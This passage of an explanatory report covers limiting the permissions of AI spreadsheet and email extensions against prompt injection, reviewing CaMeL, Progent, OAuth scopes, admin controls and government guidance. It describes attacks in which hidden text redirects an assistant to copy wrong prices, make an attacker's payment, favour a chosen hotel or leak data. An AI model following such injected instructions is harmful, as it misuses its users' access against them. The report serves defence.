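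Planning ahead can also reduce wasted work. CaMeL checks its policies as it makes each tool call, so a long task may reach its last step before failing. Software by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole plan before the task starts. If the plan could break a rule, the software shows the model how, and the model can try to repair the plan. Some rules depend on values that are unknown until the assistant reads a file, so CaMeL's later checks are still necessary.

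Better models may reduce these drawbacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their version of CaMeL tended to reduce usefulness less as models became more capable, and only modestly for the strongest ones. Results with GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash may therefore make these systems look less practical than they would be with late-2026 models. However, a better model still cannot complete a task that a policy forbids.

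### Harm within the permitted task

None of these systems can verify that the supplier's prices are correct. If the supplier's sheet lists $900 for an item when the agreed price was $90, the assistant has permission to copy $900 into the budget. Hidden text could also cause CaMeL's quarantined model to return the wrong number. The assistant would then write that number to the intended cell, using only permissions that the task required.

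Attacks succeeded against Randori in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the assistant to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues could block the attack by not letting file contents determine a payment, but the assistant would then be unable to do what the user had asked. The CaMeL paper also treats this case as outside what its system can prevent.

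Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that persuade an assistant to prefer one legitimate option over another, such as a particular hotel. The assistant has permission to book any of the hotels, so a permission rule would not block the attacker's choice.

Time limits do little to prevent harm that happens quickly. An assistant given access to a confidential spreadsheet for one minute can copy it in that time. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that permissions whose misuse cannot be undone fall under the ceiling or require approval for each use. The employee can undo a wrong supplier price if they notice it in time, so comparing the three cells with the agreed prices would be a better safeguard than another permission rule.

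## What should developers, administrators and users do?

Google and Microsoft already offer some narrow permissions, so developers can restrict an extension without waiting for experimental systems such as Progent or CaMeL. A sensible first step is to list the tasks people want the assistant to do, then drop any permission that none of those tasks needs.

### Five tasks for the budget assistant

Suppose the finance employee, who can open 400 spreadsheets, wants a Google Sheets extension to do five things. The supplier's price list is already a tab in the budget workbook. The answers follow from Google's descriptions of its scopes, and nobody has tested them on a real extension.

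| Task | Narrowest permission | Spreadsheets within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why the budget total changed | `spreadsheets.currentonly`, with no tool for writing | 1 |
| Copy three supplier prices into the budget | `spreadsheets.currentonly`, with a tool that writes only numbers | 1 |
| Compare the budget with last year's | The same, plus `drive.file` for last year's workbook, which the employee picks | 2 |
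| Tell a manager the new total | `spreadsheets.currentonly`, and no mail permission: the assistant drafts the message and the employee sends it | 1 |
| Add up travel spending in all 400 spreadsheets every quarter | `spreadsheets.readonly` | 400 |

The first task needs only read access, but Google's scope for the open spreadsheet also allows editing, so the developer has to withhold the writing tool. For the fourth task, `gmail.send` would let the assistant send the message, but it would also let it send email to any other address. Sending the one message by hand takes little effort and avoids that risk.

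If the employee makes 20 requests a week, that is 260 in a 13-week quarter, and only the quarterly total needs access to all 400 spreadsheets. With an all-files grant, the other 259 requests would run with access they don't need. The employee could instead select all 400 files in Google's file picker, but the result would be much the same because the extension would keep that access until someone deauthorised it.

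A small, separate script without a language model could do the quarterly job. It would read the travel total from the same cell in each file, reject anything that isn't a number and write the results to a summary workbook. The company could run it from a separate account that can view those 400 files and edit the summary but lacks the scope for outside requests. The employee would open the summary and ask the assistant about it. Hidden text in the 400 files could not reach the model because the script copies only numbers.

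A thief who stole the separate account's token could still read all 400 files, so the company should revoke the grant between runs. The script also depends on every file having the same layout. If the layouts differ, the company may have to standardise them first, or allow a broader grant for one supervised run and revoke it the same day.

### What developers can change

Developers should list an extension's scopes in its manifest, because Apps Script's automatic scan can choose broader ones than the code needs. They should also compare the list with the extension's tools whenever either changes. Zhu and colleagues found six connectors with more permissions than their functions required, which is good evidence that this check finds real problems. But the check can't narrow a scope that even one necessary function needs.

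By default, extensions should have access only to the open file, with a file picker for anything else. This limits thefts like the one PromptArmor demonstrated, but it doesn't protect other tabs in the same workbook.

Reading and writing should be separate functions, so that asking about a budget can't change its figures. An extension that summarises email, to use OWASP's example, should not contain functions for deleting or sending messages. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) goes further and recommends separate roles for reading and acting, with clear boundaries between them.

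Read-only access still leaves the risk of data theft. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, points out that an agent without write access can leak data if it can see private information, read outside content and make outbound connections. A developer who can't remove the first two capabilities should concentrate on removing outbound connections.

Developers should give the model fixed operations in preference to letting it run code. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's advice for makers of phone apps, similarly recommends giving a model few tools and preferring granular functions to open-ended ones. Restricting the model to fixed operations has some of the best support of any measure, because OpenAI chose it after PromptArmor's report. It doesn't block formulas that contact outside servers, so the developer has to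 block those separately, and it leaves some users without a feature they want. If users need code, it should run in a sandbox with no network access and no user token.

A stop button should stop both the model and any work it has started. With fixed tools, the software that carries out the model's requests can refuse any further requests after the user presses stop. Scripts are harder to stop. A script can be written to check for a stop signal before opening each file, but an attacker would leave that check out. The developer therefore has to run scripts where other software can shut them down.

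After a suspected attack, someone has to both stop the extension's work and revoke its authority. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security staff, treats these as separate operations. Ending a task may leave another service with a valid token, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

Developers should also document what the model can do, including whether it can run code, which addresses it can contact and which actions need approval. Better documentation of the ChatGPT extension would not have stopped PromptArmor's attack, but an administrator who read about the scripts could have decided not to install the extension. This recommendation is a judgment, since nobody has measured whether documentation changes what administrators approve.

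### Approving applications, scopes and actions

Administrators should let staff connect only applications on an approved list. Context.ai says that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed an employee to grant broad access to a product Vercel had not bought. A list would probably have prevented that grant. It would not have helped the companies that had deliberately connected Drift, because attackers can still steal tokens from an approved supplier.

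Once an application is on the list, its scopes have to match what the company wants it to do. For example, OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT* describes two administrator roles, which different people may hold. One administrator controls which actions ChatGPT offers, such as reading or sharing a file. The other can trust ChatGPT in Google Workspace or approve the scopes those actions require.

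OpenAI advises administrators to approve the scopes for the actions their company wants, and to switch off every action that needs a scope they don't want to approve. If an action is left on without its scope approved, users may get errors, and Google's sign-in process can fail before ChatGPT can detect which scope caused the problem.

OpenAI presents matching approved scopes to enabled actions mainly as a way to avoid errors. It is also good security practice if administrators check which enabled action needs each approved scope. For example, if a company wants ChatGPT to read spreadsheets but not change them, the ChatGPT administrator switches off the actions that create, edit, move, share or delete files, and the Google administrator approves only the scopes for reading. If someone later switches editing back on by mistake, Google should still refuse the edits.

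Disabling actions in ChatGPT gives weaker protection than also removing the permissions behind them. OpenAI tells administrators to manage existing Google permissions separately, in Google Workspace, which suggests that an old grant can keep a scope after ChatGPT has stopped using it. The model could not use that scope through a disabled action, but someone who stole the token could still use the scope.

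### Who can use the extension, and what happens when it changes

OpenAI also offers role-based access, in which permissions depend on a person's role or group. In its white paper, OpenAI gives the example of one group that can use Google Drive and another that can use Notion, a note-taking service. The same system has a separate switch for the spreadsheet extension, which PromptArmor pointed companies to when it published its findings. The switch covers both Excel and Google Sheets, so a company that used it to block the Sheets extension in May would have lost the Excel one too.

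New actions need closer review than they get by default. When an administrator allows all of an app's read actions, ChatGPT also selects a setting that automatically enables any read actions the developer adds later. Allowing all read and write actions does the same for every new action. Yet OpenAI's security guide warns that a read-only connector may gain a write action in an update, and recommends blocking new actions until someone has reviewed them. To follow that advice, an administrator has to choose the option that disables new actions, then review them as they are added.

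OpenAI requires developers to label tools for the spreadsheet extension as read-only and non-destructive. The rule applies to apps built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools. Accurate labels should leave fewer ways for a hidden instruction in a spreadsheet to delete or change something elsewhere.

The label depends on the developer's honesty and care. OpenAI does not vet or certify the custom MCP apps that companies add themselves, though it says it has other protections, such as blocking known malicious domains. Even a correctly labelled tool can receive confidential data. If a misled model searches an outside service for "Q3 loss of $4 million", the search changes nothing, but the service's owner can read it. OpenAI sensibly tells companies to treat anything they send to a custom app's server as shared with an outsider.

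### Limits on where data can go

OpenAI lets administrators restrict supported apps, including Google Sheets and Outlook, to approved domains. Administrators can also use parameter constraints to limit individual values. For example, they can allow ChatGPT to share Drive files only with people in the company, or to search only for emails from approved senders. The email restriction is unusual because it limits what reaches the model, not just what leaves it.

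Companies can also claim their email domain, which prevents employees from connecting work accounts to a personal ChatGPT account. To stop employees from connecting those work accounts to other companies' products, they still need a list of approved apps in Google Workspace or Microsoft 365.

Administrators can choose when ChatGPT asks for confirmation: before every read and write, before writes only, before important actions only, or less often still. One passage of OpenAI's white paper states that ChatGPT requires confirmation for external writes, but OpenAI's page on Google Drive says only that ChatGPT "may" ask, so an administrator who relies on confirmation should test it with a harmless action first. Requiring confirmation for every read and write is probably a mistake, given how many testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

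### How the other companies' controls compare

Google's scopes give firmer protection than a switch inside ChatGPT, because Google can refuse a request whatever the assistant's software does. But they are coarser: Google has one scope for sending mail, whereas OpenAI's parameter constraints can limit the recipients. A company that uses both can limit the type of action as well as its details. Google's manifest can also restrict which outside addresses a script can contact, but the developer sets that list, not the customer's administrator.

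Microsoft 365 administrators can assign an add-in to particular users or groups. For connectors, they can withhold consent for a Graph permission and limit some applications to chosen SharePoint sites. This site limit works only if the product supports it, and the Claude connector did not when ad-cloud-sec reviewed it.

Anthropic's main protections in Excel are a warning about outside connections and advice to use only trusted spreadsheets. Both depend on what the user does at the moment of the attack. OpenAI's action switches and Microsoft's consent settings are better for a large company, because one careful administrator can decide for thousands of people.

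### Old grants and records

Administrators should review grants regularly and revoke those nobody uses. OpenAI says that existing Google connections remain when it introduces new scopes, so a new consent screen does not remove old access. Long-lived refresh tokens are a good reason for these reviews, but how often to hold them is a matter of judgment. It also makes sense to review a grant as soon as an employee changes jobs or an extension gains a major function.

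Records of what an assistant did help a company work out what it has lost. OpenAI's security guide recommends recording at least:

- who started the work, and which agent and task were involved
- the relevant context and policy, with little or no sensitive content
- each tool action and its destination
- any approvals the action required, and whether software allowed or blocked it
- the result, and what changed.

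Companies can retrieve the spreadsheet extension's prompts and responses through OpenAI's Compliance API, but these might not be enough to investigate an attack like PromptArmor's. The prompt would show an employee asking for help with a data set, but the conversation record might not list the files a script had opened. The company would also need the office suite's records of file access.

Logs also create risks, since a full copy of every prompt is another store of confidential data. They don't prevent theft either. If a script copies a dozen workbooks in a few minutes, an alert the next morning can help administrators respond, but it comes too late to stop the copying.

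### What users should check

Users should check the consent screen to see which files an extension can open and what it can do with them. They should read the wording carefully, because "View your Google Spreadsheets" means all of them, while the phrase about spreadsheets in which the application has been installed seems to mean only the open one. They should be especially careful with requests to send mail or connect to outside services, because an extension could use either to send data elsewhere.

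Users should refuse a scope if they don't plan to use the feature that needs it. An extension that edits budgets, for example, has no obvious need to read mail. If the consent screen has checkboxes, the user can leave mail access unchecked and grant it later if something useful doesn't work. If the extension won't run without it, the user has to decide whether the extension is worth the access.

Users can't narrow an all-files scope to one file with checkboxes. If their employer allows it, they can get a similar result by connecting the extension to a second account that can open only the budget. The extension then can't reach the other 399 spreadsheets, however broad its permissions are. This is inconvenient, but it may be the only way to limit a product's access when its developer offers no smaller permission.

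To remove a grant they no longer trust, users should:

1. Stop any running work, and pause or delete scheduled tasks.
2. Revoke the application's access in their Google or Microsoft account settings.
3. Disconnect the account in the assistant's own settings.
4. Delete chats and saved memories that contain information they don't want the assistant to keep.
5. If they suspect theft, tell their administrator, remove unfamiliar file shares and change any passwords that were in the exposed files.

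Scheduled tasks are easy to forget. ChatGPT can run a task whenever a new message arrives in a connected Gmail account, so it may be reading strangers' text while the user is away. Disconnecting Gmail stops this monitoring, but according to OpenAI, disconnecting an app does not delete existing chats or memories. If an administrator has set up a separate index of the company's files, disconnecting Drive does not remove that index either.

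### What official guidance asks for

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote its May 2026 guidance with two US agencies, CISA and the NSA, and their counterparts in the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend giving AI agents only the privileges each task requires, restricting them to approved tools, and issuing credentials for powerful actions only when needed. They want people, not the agent, to decide which actions require human approval. They also recommend preventing agents from writing to their own logs.

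In one invented scenario, a company's purchasing agent resembles a badly configured office assistant. The company gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it first installs the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because the agent had permission to do all of this.

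The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out an assistant for a confidential budget, and probably one for most work mailboxes. Many companies clearly use assistants for such work anyway, and the guidance gives them little help in deciding how much sensitive data an assistant should handle.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published more specific interim advice on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will eventually replace. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the centre counts OAuth grants as part of an agent's "blast radius", the harm it could do if something went wrong. The NCSC also tells organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards and to make sure they can halt an agent immediately.

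Heaton describes the centre's four levels of network access. A level 1 agent can reach the whole internet, a level 2 agent only approved destinations, and a level 3 agent only the service that runs its model. A level 4 agent can reach nothing outside its sandbox, which also contains the model. The budget assistant could do the first four tasks at level 3 if the office suite carried out its file operations. Level 2 is more realistic for an assistant with connectors, but the attacks on Copilot showed that an approved service can pass data on to an attacker.

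Some of this advice fits office extensions poorly. The NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity, but an extension normally acts through its user's account. The office suite's records may therefore show an edit under the employee's name even if a hidden instruction caused it. The joint guidance recommends human review when data is sent out of a network, but reviewing every request a connector makes would require far too many prompts.

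For smaller organisations, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre offers a shorter list that is easier to act on, including read-only access where possible, limits on who can enable connectors, an inventory of connectors, and caps on tool calls and spending. Like the larger agencies, it does not say which Google or Microsoft permission is narrow enough for a given task. Granting the minimum is a good principle, but someone still has to work out what the minimum is for each task, as in the budget assistant example.

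OWASP's recommendations have a clearer link to recorded incidents. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the latest list draws on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and that OWASP now advises designing systems on the assumption that the model will be fooled. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, which supports the project, said that expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. Prompt injection is still first on the list, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded incidents involve it.

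The incident data help show which problems are common but do not show which remedies work. The best tests of remedies come from research such as Progent, and they support enforced limits on tools. Those tests did not cover lists of approved applications, regular reviews of granted permissions or better logs. Companies have long used such measures to manage other software, and they are cheap enough to adopt on judgment alone.
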